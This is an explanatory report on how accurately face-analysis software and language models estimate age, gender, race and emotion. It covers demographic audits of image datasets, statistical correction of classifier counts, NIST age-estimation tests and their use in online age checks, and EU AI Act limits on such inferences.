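Imgrund and colleagues measured how much recognizing a person shifts a language model's age estimate by comparing language models with MiVOLO, whose training pictures probably include few celebrities. Gemini 3 Flash's estimates differed from MiVOLO's by 3.03 years on random pictures from a celebrity collection and by 4.48 years on pictures of people Gemini could name. Recognition therefore seems to shift Gemini's estimates by about a year and a half. The shift was only 0.27 years for the newer Gemma 4.

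This habit probably doesn't explain why language models do so well. When the researchers altered the models' internal activations to suppress recognition, the age error fell by 10.8% on average. The language models' errors were about seven years smaller than the specialised models' on FG-NET, which contains no celebrities, but only three to four years smaller on IMDB-WIKI and CACD, two celebrity collections. These figures come from Ren's study, although Ren writes that celebrity pictures gave the language models their biggest advantage.

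Gender scores for language models are less consistent. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models on images from two video collections made by the same project. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled gender correctly for 96.7% of people in one collection and 97.5% in the other. Microsoft's small Phi-4 Multimodal scored 95.4% in the first but 48.8% in the second, no better than guessing. Gemini's age estimates were within five years for 40% to 66% of people, depending on their age group. The three smaller models were that close for only 8% to 32% of people aged 70 or over.

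The choice may still depend on cost and privacy. Ren estimates that processing a million pictures through a language model's online service costs $200 to $1,000 and takes one to five seconds per picture. A specialised model takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per picture and costs almost nothing to run once installed. It also keeps the photographs on the user's own computer, whereas most of the language models in the test require sending every face to another company. MiVOLO is an option for a large private collection. Its average age error is less than a year larger than Gemini 3 Flash's, but it doesn't estimate race.

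## Counting demographic groups in large image collections

Researchers use these toolkits most often to count people by demographic group. They run thousands of images through DeepFace or FairFace, add up the labels and report which groups appear too often or too rarely. Mistakes don't distort a count if they cancel out, but DeepFace's gender mistakes often don't, because in most tests it labels far more women as men than men as women.

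### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B contains billions of captioned images from the web, and developers have used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million image addresses from its English and multilingual parts to find out which demographic groups the images show. Fewer than half (464,161) still led to the original image. They used RetinaFace to detect faces in these images, discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels and kept 79,902.

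DeepFace and FairFace each estimated age, gender and race for every face, and a third model, Emo-AffectNet, labelled the expressions. To make the results comparable, the team merged FairFace's two Asian classes and sorted DeepFace's ages into FairFace's bands.

| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 57% to 61% | over 70% |
| Most common ages | 20–39, more in their twenties | 20–39, more in their thirties |
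| Largest racial group | white | white |
| Middle Eastern and Asian faces | more Middle Eastern, fewer Asian | fewer Middle Eastern, more Asian |
| Women among Black faces | slightly more than expected | fewer than expected |

White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, and both toolkits classified few faces as Black, Indian or Latino. The multilingual part was only slightly more diverse in race and age than the English one, and it had a larger majority of men.

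Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but this covers only random sampling error. The toolkits' estimates of the share of men differ by roughly 20 times that margin.

The team defends the toolkits as "generally robust" and cites their published scores, including gender accuracy of 97.44% for DeepFace and 94% for FairFace. If both scores held on LAION-5B, the toolkits would disagree on at most 8.6% of faces, so their counts of men could differ by at most 8.6% of the total. The counts differ by more than that, so at least one of the scores doesn't apply to these images.

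Their other defence is that two independent models show the same pattern. For race, the models aren't independent, because DeepFace's race model was trained on FairFace's photographs and labels. In tests, both also fail to classify most or many Latino faces as Latino, so they would report few Latino people even if the collection contained plenty. The low count of Black people is more believable, because both classify most Black faces correctly.

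DeepFace's gender model was trained on different photographs from FairFace's, so their agreement on gender is stronger evidence. FairFace has also been more accurate than DeepFace on gender in every comparison so far. The male majority in LAION-5B is therefore probably real, but closer to FairFace's 59% than to DeepFace's 70%. If 59% is right and DeepFace labels nearly all men correctly, it must have labelled about a quarter of the women as men. Such errors could also explain the disagreement about Black women, the group on which DeepFace did worst in the tests by Doh and colleagues.

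### Angry men and happy women

The audit also found that angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones disproportionately female. It measured such links with Ducher's *Z*, which is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. For anger and men, it works out as

*Z* = (share of men among angry faces − share of men among all faces) / (1 − share of men among all faces)

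With FairFace's labels, *Z* was 0.42. If 59% of all faces are male, this means that about 76% of the angry ones are.

Some of this could come from the classifiers. People make the same kind of mistake. In *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* (Bayet, Pascalis and colleagues, 2015), adults sorted 120 faces by gender and were more likely to answer "male" when the face was angry. Five- and six-year-olds showed the same tendency. DeepFace is especially suspect because it recognised far fewer "unhappy" than "happy" women among generated faces.

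FairFace's result is harder to explain by gender errors. To turn a true male share of 59% among angry faces into 76%, it would have to label about 42% of angry women as men. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that FairFace labelled at least 97% of each gender correctly in a check on 4,000 generated faces for each emotion. The expression labels are less reliable. Emo-AffectNet is 66.4% accurate on its own test set, and it would produce the same link between men and anger if it mistakes men's neutral faces for angry ones more often than women's.

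### What a 70% match proves

Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, used DeepFace to check human labels rather than to produce them. The team made 360 pictures of doctors, nurses and surgeons with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and three of the researchers agreed on each person's apparent sex, race and age. The team then ran DeepFace on 160 of the pictures and treated a match rate of at least 70% as validation of the human labels.

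DeepFace found a face in only 103 of the 160 images. On those, it agreed with the researchers' labels 86.1% of the time for sex, 80.0% for race and 78.6% for age. All three rates met the study's threshold for agreement.

The threshold is very low for an attribute with two classes. DeepFace matched the researchers on 95.3% of men but 71.0% of women, which implies that the researchers labelled about 38% of the faces as women and DeepFace about 30%. Labelling every face "man" would therefore have matched DeepFace about 70% of the time.

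Even a high match rate doesn't show who is right. If the researchers are correct with probability *a* and DeepFace with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a two-class label with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If researchers label gender correctly 97% of the time, DeepFace is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 86% of faces. Swapping the two accuracies gives the same result. If both tend to mistake the same women for men, they will agree more often because they share those errors.

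Agrawal and colleagues attribute the mismatches partly to DeepFace's own biases and partly to its race classes, which don't include American Indians or Pacific Islanders. They are probably right, but those faults also make DeepFace an unreliable way to check the human labels. The human labels may well be good, but a better test would have been to have two groups of people label the same pictures independently.

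### How errors distort a count

Let *p* be the true share of women in a collection, *s* the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly, and *t* the share of men whom it labels correctly. The faces labelled "woman" consist of the correctly labelled women and the mislabelled men, so the reported share of women is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)

DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1% of the women (*s*) and 99.6% of the men (*t*) in a test on neutral Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces. At those rates, it would label about 26% of a collection as women when the true share is half (*q* = 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.004). The table applies the formula to other collections and compares DeepFace with FairFace, which correctly labelled 96.8% of the women and 98.9% of the men in the same test.

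| True share of women | Reported by DeepFace | Reported by FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% | 49% |
| 70% | 36% | 68% |
| 90% | 46% | 87% |

At these rates DeepFace would report a male majority even in a collection that is 90% women.

Smaller error rates can also distort demographic counts. For *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, and the workers labeled 64.2% of them as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%. One with 86% accuracy estimated it at 53.2%, which hides most of the imbalance. Even the better classifier's measurement error was larger than the improvements in generator fairness claimed by several earlier papers.

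### Correcting the count

If *s* and *t* are known, the formula for *q* can be solved for the true share:

*p* = (*q* − (1 − *t*)) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

For DeepFace's 25.75%, the correction gives (0.2575 − 0.004) / 0.507, or 50%. Teo and colleagues applied the same correction to their StyleGAN2 faces. It raised the better classifier's estimate from 61.0% to 63.8% and the weaker one's from 53.2% to 63.6%, both close to the true 64.2%.

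The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by *s* + *t* − 1 also magnifies random error. At DeepFace's rates the divisor is about a half, so the margin of error doubles. Uncertainty about *s* matters even more. If a researcher measured *s* on only 100 women, the estimate could be off by ten percentage points, and so could the corrected share. Teo and colleagues leave this uncertainty out of their confidence intervals by treating the error rates as exact, which is reasonable only with a large test set.

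With several groups, each wrong label can go to several places, so a single pair of rates isn't enough. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be the share of people in group *j* to whom the classifier gives label *i*. The reported share for label *i* is then

*qᵢ* = *Mᵢ₁p₁* + *Mᵢ₂p₂* + … + *Mᵢₖpₖ*

For all *k* groups at once, the equation is **q** = **Mp**, and the correction is **p** = **M**⁻¹**q**. **M** is a confusion matrix with each true group's counts divided by that group's total.

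Jansen publishes such matrices with the new model and gives an example from a collection of real advertisements:

| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.9% | 61.6% |
| Black | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| Asian | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Hispanic | 0.7% | 2.6% |

White people make up 60.9% of the population in the census figures Jansen uses for comparison. Their share of the people in the advertisements seemed four percentage points higher before the correction and almost the same after it.

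The Hispanic figure casts doubt on this conclusion. Jansen's human annotators labelled 10.6% of people in advertisements as Hispanic, four times the corrected share. If 10.6% is right for the whole collection, the combined share of the other three groups is eight percentage points too high. If most of that excess is in the white share, white people would make up about 54% of people in the advertisements and be under-represented. However, the two Hispanic figures may describe different pictures, because the correction would reproduce the annotators' shares exactly on the pictures used to measure **M**, with the same weighting.

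### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on the new images as on the test images. DeepFace's estimate of 70% men in LAION-5B stays at 70% when corrected with the error rates from Serengil's Wikipedia portraits, but falls to 42% with those from the neutral Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces. Neither test used LAION-5B images, so neither correction is trustworthy. Teo and colleagues did get good results with error rates from real celebrity portraits, but their StyleGAN2 generator was trained on the same collection and produced very similar faces.

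Very small groups are also hard to count. Suppose 1% of people in a collection are Indian, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also gives the label to 1% of everybody else. It will label 1.9% of the collection Indian, and about half of those people will belong to other groups. Correcting the count means subtracting that 1%, so a small mistake in the estimated error rate can double the answer or make it negative. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, DeepFace labelled 0.7% of 8,000 generated people as Indian, or about 56 faces. It could have produced that many by mislabelling one in 140 people from other groups.

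Correction with a matrix also becomes unreliable when a classifier assigns labels to two groups at similar rates. If it labels 8% of Hispanic people and 0.5% of white people as Hispanic, the correction for those two groups divides by 0.075. An error of half a percentage point in the reported share then changes the corrected share by nearly seven points.

The correction can distort results most when the error rate depends on the trait under study. In *My Kind of Woman*, Doh and Karagianni (2024) tested DeepFace on 2,324 faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace labelled the gender of 67.5% of the women correctly when the prompt said "attractive" and 21.2% when it said "unattractive". It labelled nearly all the men correctly in both cases.

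Suppose a researcher uses DeepFace to test whether an image generator draws unattractive people as men, and half the people in each of the two image sets are really women. The last column of this table uses the same average error rate for both sets.

| Prompt | True share of women | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "attractive" | 50% | 34% | 77% |
| "unattractive" | 50% | 11% | 23% |

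The researcher would find a 23-point gap where none exists, and the correction would widen it to 53 points. Both estimates would return to 50% only if the researcher corrected each set using its own error rates.

DeepFace's gender errors also affect comparisons between image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that the share of men fell from 77.3% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 70.1% with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But DeepFace also correctly classifies more of the women in newer pictures (76.5% with version 3.5 Medium, up from 51.1%). Correcting for those rates would put the share of men at about 56% for the older generator and 61% for the newer one, which reverses the trend. The reported improvement could therefore come entirely from DeepFace, although the rates come from other prompts and a slightly different generator, so they don't show that the newer one is worse.

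### Hand-labelled samples and second opinions

The best protection against classifier errors is to have people label a random sample of the collection. For that sample, the researcher subtracts the share of women in the classifier's labels from the share in the human labels, then adds the difference to the classifier's share for the whole collection. This method doesn't require error rates measured on other images.

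If people label a sample of 1,000 faces from a collection that is half female, their labels alone estimate the female share with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Adding a classifier's labels for the whole collection reduces the margin to about 0.9 points with FairFace, but only to 2.7 with DeepFace, assuming the error rates from the Stable Diffusion 2.1 test. DeepFace adds so little precision here that the researcher could leave it out.

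The 50-picture check in *Newer Is Not Fairer* was too small to measure how often DeepFace labels women as men. If both of its mismatches were errors of this kind, DeepFace mislabelled two of about 14 women, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Even at 43%, about 59% of the people in the study's images would be men, so its finding of a male majority probably stands, though the size of that majority is much less certain.

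The sample should also include pictures without a usable face. *Newer Is Not Fairer* says that DeepFace detected a face in all 8,100 images, but the researchers had switched off `enforce_detection`, so DeepFace would have returned a label for every picture whether or not it found a face. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei and colleagues replaced pictures in which their detector found no face. They replaced the most under "fearful", where several generators drew people covering their faces with their hands. Their results for fear therefore describe only people whose faces were visible.

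Researchers who compare conditions need to check the classifier in each one. Wei and colleagues did this for all six emotions in their audit of 56,000 generated faces. They found more men under the four negative emotions, and classifier error is an unlikely cause because FairFace's accuracy on gender was stable across emotions. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) builds a similar idea into its estimation method for studies of automated decisions. It separates people by the decision they received and trains a different estimator of group shares for each decision, so the error rates can differ between decisions.

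Running a second classifier takes little extra work, and its results are worth reporting, especially if it learned from different data. A large disagreement, as with gender in LAION-5B, is a clear warning that the counts may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A different kind of measure can add more. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, a study of basketball referees, coded players' race with FairFace and with human raters, and also measured skin tone. Its main finding was that referees called fewer fouls on players unlike themselves after publicity about racial bias. This appeared for both race and skin tone, so a quirk in FairFace's race labels is unlikely to explain it.

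An accurate count also needs a suitable comparison. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call white people over-represented compared with an equal split among six races, about 16% each, while Jansen compares advertisements with the US census. A collection that is 55% white has far too many white people by the first standard and slightly too few by the second. Job statistics can be just as ambiguous. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares generated "cleaners" with a workforce that is 46% women, but that figure combines janitors, of whom about 29% are women, with maids and housekeepers, of whom about 89% are. Women made up 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners, which is too few by any of these figures, but the shortfall could be from 9 to 81 percentage points.

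## Official tests of age estimation and their use in online age checks

An online age check judges each visitor separately, so errors can't cancel out as they can in a count of people by age group. An error matters only if it puts a visitor on the wrong side of the age limit. If the limit is 18, a one-year error can let in a 17-year-old, but mistaking a 40-year-old for a 50-year-old has no effect.

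Several countries now require websites to check users' ages, and some of the largest platforms do this by estimating age from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of commercial age-estimation software.

### What NIST tests

Developers anywhere in the world can send finished programs to NIST free of charge, at most once every four months, and NIST runs them on its own computers. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's report on the results, covered six algorithms at first and 33 by August 2025. The 33 came from 20 developers, mostly companies that sell identity or age checks.

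None of the 33 is DeepFace, FairFace, InsightFace or MiVOLO, and the trade press has not named any of these toolkits among the 2026 entries. The open toolkits therefore have no official score. DeepFace is probably far behind the leaders. Its average error on mug shots was 6.5 years in Ren's test, while the best algorithm in NIST's test was off by 1.9 years on mug shots of people aged 18 to 24. The two tests used different photographs and ages, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

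NIST uses about 11.5 million photographs from four government collections. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), the results page for one algorithm, describes how officials took them. The table also gives the lowest and highest mean absolute error (MAE) for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 edition of the report.

| Photographs | Number | Conditions | Lowest MAE | Highest MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
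| Visa applications | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico, small images | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | webcam, often poor light or a turned head | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Mug shots | 1.5 million | standard police portraits | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Immigration applications | 1.1 million | plain background, no glasses | 2.2 | 5.9 |

The ages come from official records, so they are more trustworthy than the labels in most web collections. The mug shots list age only to the nearest year, while the other three sets list it to the day.

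The kind of photograph can affect accuracy as much as the choice of software. One algorithm, inbut-000, had an MAE of 2.8 years on mug shots and 10.5 on visa photographs. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, had an MAE of 3.3 years on immigration applications and 4.3 on border photographs with its newest algorithm in the report. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the people in the immigration and border sets as demographically the same, so the webcams used for the border photographs probably caused the larger error.

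The MAE also leaves out faces for which the software returns no age estimate. Jumio's algorithm failed to process 4.3% of the border photographs, while most of the others failed on almost none.

### Average errors in 2026

NIST ran the first six algorithms on visa photographs it had used in a 2014 test. Over the decade, the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. Developers have kept submitting new versions, and NIST last updated the results on 29 July 2026, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026).

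The lowest error the trade press reported from the 2026 updates is 1.71 years. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, quotes it in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. It applies only to white men aged 18 to 30, in mug shots with at least 120 pixels between the eyes. Tombs argues these are the NIST pictures most like a phone selfie. They may be similar in resolution, but police photographers also control the light and the pose.

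Errors vary with region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It compares six regions in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, which leaves out people born in Western Europe or the Americas. In February, the American company ROC had the lowest errors for West African men (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and South Asian women (2.5), according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In the first round of tests, every algorithm had larger errors for women than for men in every age band and on every set of photographs.

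Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported first-round errors of about 2.5 to 5.2 years for children aged 13 to 16. By August 2025, the best algorithm's error was 2.06 years and the tenth-best's was 3.86, according to figures Tombs gave in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Even an error of 2.06 years is large for a service that has to tell a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old.

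### Why the average error is the wrong measure at an age limit

An age check compares the software's age estimate with a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of under-age people whom the software places at or above the threshold. The false negative rate is the share of people above the legal age whom it places below the threshold.

The MAE doesn't determine either rate, since it doesn't reflect the direction of the errors. With a threshold of 18, a program that adds 2.4 years to everyone's age accepts every 16-year-old and one that subtracts 2.4 years rejects them all, though both have an MAE of 2.4 years.

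For a more realistic example, suppose the estimates are right on average and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 3 years. For a bell curve, MAE = σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so this program has an MAE of 2.4 years, the same as the other two. The share of people of true age *a* who pass a threshold *T* is

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. For someone who has just turned 16 and a threshold of 18, (*T* − *a*) / σ is 2/3, and 25% pass. The table applies the same formula to other ages, each counted from the birthday.

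| True age | Estimated 18 or over | Estimated 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 25% | 0.13% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 5% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 95% |

Letting in a quarter of 16-year-olds would defeat the purpose of the check, so services usually add a buffer. Under a "Challenge 25" rule, the software accepts only people it estimates to be 25 or over. Everyone else has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or a credit card. In the example, the rule cuts the share of 16-year-olds who pass from one in four to about one in 750. But it also requires 95% of 20-year-olds to provide other proof, even though they are old enough.

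The bell-curve formula can underestimate how many minors would pass an age check. On the immigration photographs, one of the Czech Technical University's algorithms (cvut-003) had an MAE of 2.4 years for people aged 18 to 24. The formula predicts that about 0.2% of 14- to 17-year-olds would pass Challenge 25, but Hanaoka and colleagues measured 0.8% for boys and 2.9% for girls. Either large overestimates are more common than a bell curve predicts, or the algorithm overestimates teenagers' ages more than young adults'. A company that calculated its risk from the MAE would have set the buffer too low.

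A larger buffer stops more children but also sends more adults to a second check. Rijo describes one company's algorithm for which raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the false positive rate (the share of children wrongly admitted) from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8.2% to 19.9%. At those rates, a site with a million under-age visitors and ten million adult visitors would admit 26,000 fewer children and challenge nearly 1.2 million more adults.

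### Who gets through

These are the shares of 14- to 17-year-olds who would pass Challenge 25 with some of the algorithms in the August 2025 edition. The photographs come from the immigration applications, and the MAE is for people aged 18 to 24 in the same set.

| Algorithm | MAE | Boys who pass | Girls who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics (001) | 2.3 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Cognitec (000) | 2.5 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
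| Idemia (002) | 2.6 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Cyberlink (001) | 2.6 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Dermalog (002) | 3.6 | 3.4% | 16.7% |
| Daon (000) | 4.1 | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Innovatrics has the lowest average error of the six, but it lets through more than twice as many girls as Idemia does. Idemia and Cyberlink have the same average error, but Cyberlink lets through over six times as many boys.

Girls pass more often than boys with five of these six algorithms. Among adults, an algorithm that the identity company Entrust entered in May 2026 wrongly challenged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. These were the lowest rate so far for women and the second-lowest for men. Software that tends to estimate female faces as older than male ones would produce both patterns, although the figures come from different companies'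 algorithms.

Region of birth can make an even larger difference. Rijo cites a first-round algorithm that would have let 6% of 17-year-old men from Eastern Europe and 84% of those from West Africa pass Challenge 25. ROC's average error of 2.5 years for West African men suggests that newer software is much better, but an average can't show how many 17-year-olds still pass.

Dermalog's version in the table had a poor result for girls, but its next version had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in the May update, at 1.7%. The two figures may not cover the same ages or photographs. Still, a company's old score is a poor guide to its current product, and a customer needs to know which version it is buying.

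### Why several companies can claim first place

In March 2026, ROC (2026) announced that it ranked first in the world for "child online safety", meaning the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16, and first on mug shots. ROC counted only each company's latest entry. In the same results, its algorithm ranked 25th on the false positive rate for ages 17 to 22. A month earlier, Yoti had led on high-resolution mug shots, Regula on the comparison across regions, and Innovatrics on mug shots overall.

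These claims can all be true. Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best in every case, because accuracy depends on sex, age, region of birth, picture quality and combinations of these. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, adds that the ranking also depends on the weight given to each age and on the threshold.

A site that sells alcohol should therefore compare false positive rates for people just below the legal age, using the challenge age it plans to set. A children's chat service will find the errors at ages 12 and 13 more useful. Both should give most weight to results on pictures like the ones their users will send.

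### Britain's rules and the platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services, including pornography sites, to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. In January 2025 Ofcom, the regulator, listed facial age estimation among the methods that can meet this standard, along with photo identification, credit card checks, checks with banks and mobile networks, digital identity services and age estimates based on an email address. Asking visitors to type in a date of birth doesn't meet it.

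Demand for age checks rose quickly, and Yoti's app neared the top of the download charts in July 2025, the month of the main deadline. By November Yoti had completed a billion age checks, and its revenue for the year grew by 62% to £29 million. Instagram and Facebook use Yoti's facial age estimation. TikTok had also signed up by January 2026, and Minecraft planned to use it to control access to chat.

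These figures measure how widely platforms use the technology, not how well it works, because a count of completed checks includes the children who passed and the adults who failed. To judge a rollout such as TikTok's, outsiders would need to know how many users the software challenged, how many of them then proved they were old enough, and how many under-age users a later check found. NIST's error rates can't replace these counts, because they describe decisions based on a single photograph, without the second chances and fallback checks that a platform offers.

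### Australia's limit of 16

Australia set a harder task on 10 December 2025, when its law began requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Earlier that year, a government-funded trial of age-check products had concluded that such checks could work in Australia but no single method suited every situation. In January 2026 the country's eSafety Commissioner reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This total doesn't measure the accuracy of face estimation, because one child can have several accounts and platforms can find accounts without scanning a face.

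The lower limit causes two problems. First, the software has to distinguish between people who look very alike. Ofcom has noted that current methods distinguish adults from under-18s reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, and face estimation is less accurate at younger ages. The best error for ages 13 to 16 is 2.06 years. If errors of that size were unbiased and followed a bell curve, a threshold of 16 would let through 22% of people who had just turned 14 and stop 35% of those who had just turned 17.

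Second, there is little room for a buffer. Challenge 25 adds seven years to a limit of 18. Adding seven years to Australia's limit of 16 would give a challenge age of 23, and nearly every user between 16 and 20 would need another proof of age. Many 16-year-olds have no credit card or driving licence. A smaller buffer would admit more 14- and 15-year-olds.

### The case for face estimation

The main argument for estimating age from a face is that most adults don't have to show who they are. A document check reveals a name and an exact date of birth to a website that needs only confirmation that the visitor is over 18. Face estimation needs one picture, and Hanaoka and colleagues note that the software can work without storing the picture or any data derived from it. The Swiss company Privately has a model of less than 20 megabytes that takes about 64 milliseconds per face and runs in the user's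 browser, so the photograph never leaves the device.

The privacy benefit depends on how the company sets up the service. The company can delete the image at once or keep it, and the user usually can't tell which. Software that runs on the user's own device is better in this respect, because an outside expert can check whether it sends the image anywhere.

Document checks can also fail, since children can borrow a parent's card and forged documents can fool software. Biometric Update called the results of a 2025 US government test of document validation "sobering". Patrick Grother, one of the scientists behind NIST's report, said in 2024 that face estimation could be as effective as checking the birth date on an identity card. This is plausible for an age limit of 18 with a large buffer, where the best algorithms have false positive rates of around 1%.

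An industry trade body also argued, in response to NIST's August 2025 results, that age estimation is more accurate on real-world photographs than in these tests. Yoti's errors were smaller on mug shots (2.4 years) than on border photographs (4.3 years), which supports this claim for people with a good phone camera. A user with an old phone in a dark room may get an error closer to the one for border photographs.

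### The case against it

Challenge 25 removes much of the privacy benefit of age estimation for adults just over the age limit. A 40-year-old can usually pass with a face scan alone, but almost every 20-year-old has to show a document or card as well. Those who have neither can't get in, although they are legally old enough.

The errors are also uneven. Some adults will fail repeatedly because they look young for their age, which an average such as "8.2% of adults challenged" does not show. When the false positive rate differs by region of birth, the check also protects some children less than others. A service could set a separate challenge age for each group, but it would have to ask for or guess each visitor's ethnicity, which most people would find more intrusive than showing an ID card.

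The evidence is least certain on how easily children can cheat. Hanaoka and colleagues didn't test disguises, make-up, other deliberate tricks or repeated attempts. Commercial services add a liveness check, which is supposed to reject printed photographs and replayed videos, but NIST's age scores don't include it. An older friend's live face would easily pass such a check.

Retrying an age check could make a big difference to the result. NIST ran the first six algorithms on about 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took almost daily from 2000 onwards. Even the most consistent algorithm's estimates had a day-to-day standard deviation of more than two years, and all six overestimated his age by about five years on average.

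If a 17-year-old's estimates varied by two years around the correct age, each attempt would have a 31% chance of passing a threshold of 18, and the chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts would be 67%. Challenge 25 would stop nearly all such attempts. But if the software also overestimated that person's age by five years, as it did Kalina's, at least one of three attempts would pass 19% of the time. Estimates from attempts a minute apart would probably vary less than those from pictures taken on different days, but changing the light or taking off a pair of glasses can also shift the estimate. A service can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts, but this also blocks more adults whose first picture was poor.

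## Legal limits on inferring traits from faces

Britain's regulator accepts face-based age estimates as a way to protect children. The European Union's AI Act allows some estimates and bans others, depending on the trait, the person and the setting. A shop may estimate a customer's age from a camera image, but it may not infer the customer's race or a cashier's mood.

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices in Article 5, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems and requires some others to be disclosed to the people they affect. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

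### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. It does not cover software that judges the tone of a written text.

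The Act's examples of emotions include five of the six that DeepFace recognises (all but fear), and the list is not exhaustive. Noting that somebody is smiling doesn't count as emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy does. A program that reports only muscle movements is therefore outside the ban until someone uses its output to infer a feeling. DeepFace, however, directly outputs labels such as "happy" or "angry". Under the guidelines, calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban, which would weaken an employer's argument that these labels describe only how a face looks.

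"Workplace" includes shops, vehicles and video calls, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees'. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't look for anxiety. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists monitoring the attention of students or teachers as a banned use.

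The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission's guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and rule out general monitoring of stress, burnout or job satisfaction. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge that person's work. Detecting a tired driver needs no exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the results never reach the personnel department or affect the worker's job.

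### Race and other sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Unlike the emotion ban, it applies in every setting, but it does not cover age or gender.

A company can't avoid the ban by keeping only totals. The European Commission's guidelines give software that counts people by age, gender and ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation, because the program has to classify each person before it can count them. The guidelines treat sorting people by skin colour differently, so the skin-tone measures that some researchers prefer to race labels are not banned in themselves, though using skin tone to guess race would be.

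The main exception allows the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs. The Commission's main reason is that developers may need race labels to check whether their training data represent all groups. The ban also doesn't cover technically necessary features that only work as part of another service, such as a filter for previewing a product on one's own face.

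The scope of the dataset exception is unclear. The article exempts "any" labelling of a lawful dataset, so a shop might store its camera footage, sort the customers by race a week later and claim that it was only labelling a dataset. A regulator would probably reject that claim, because the guidelines' examples concern fairer training data, medical diagnosis and police work, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

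### Uses that the Act permits

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk. Its suppliers will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then generally won't have to meet these requirements unless their design changes significantly.

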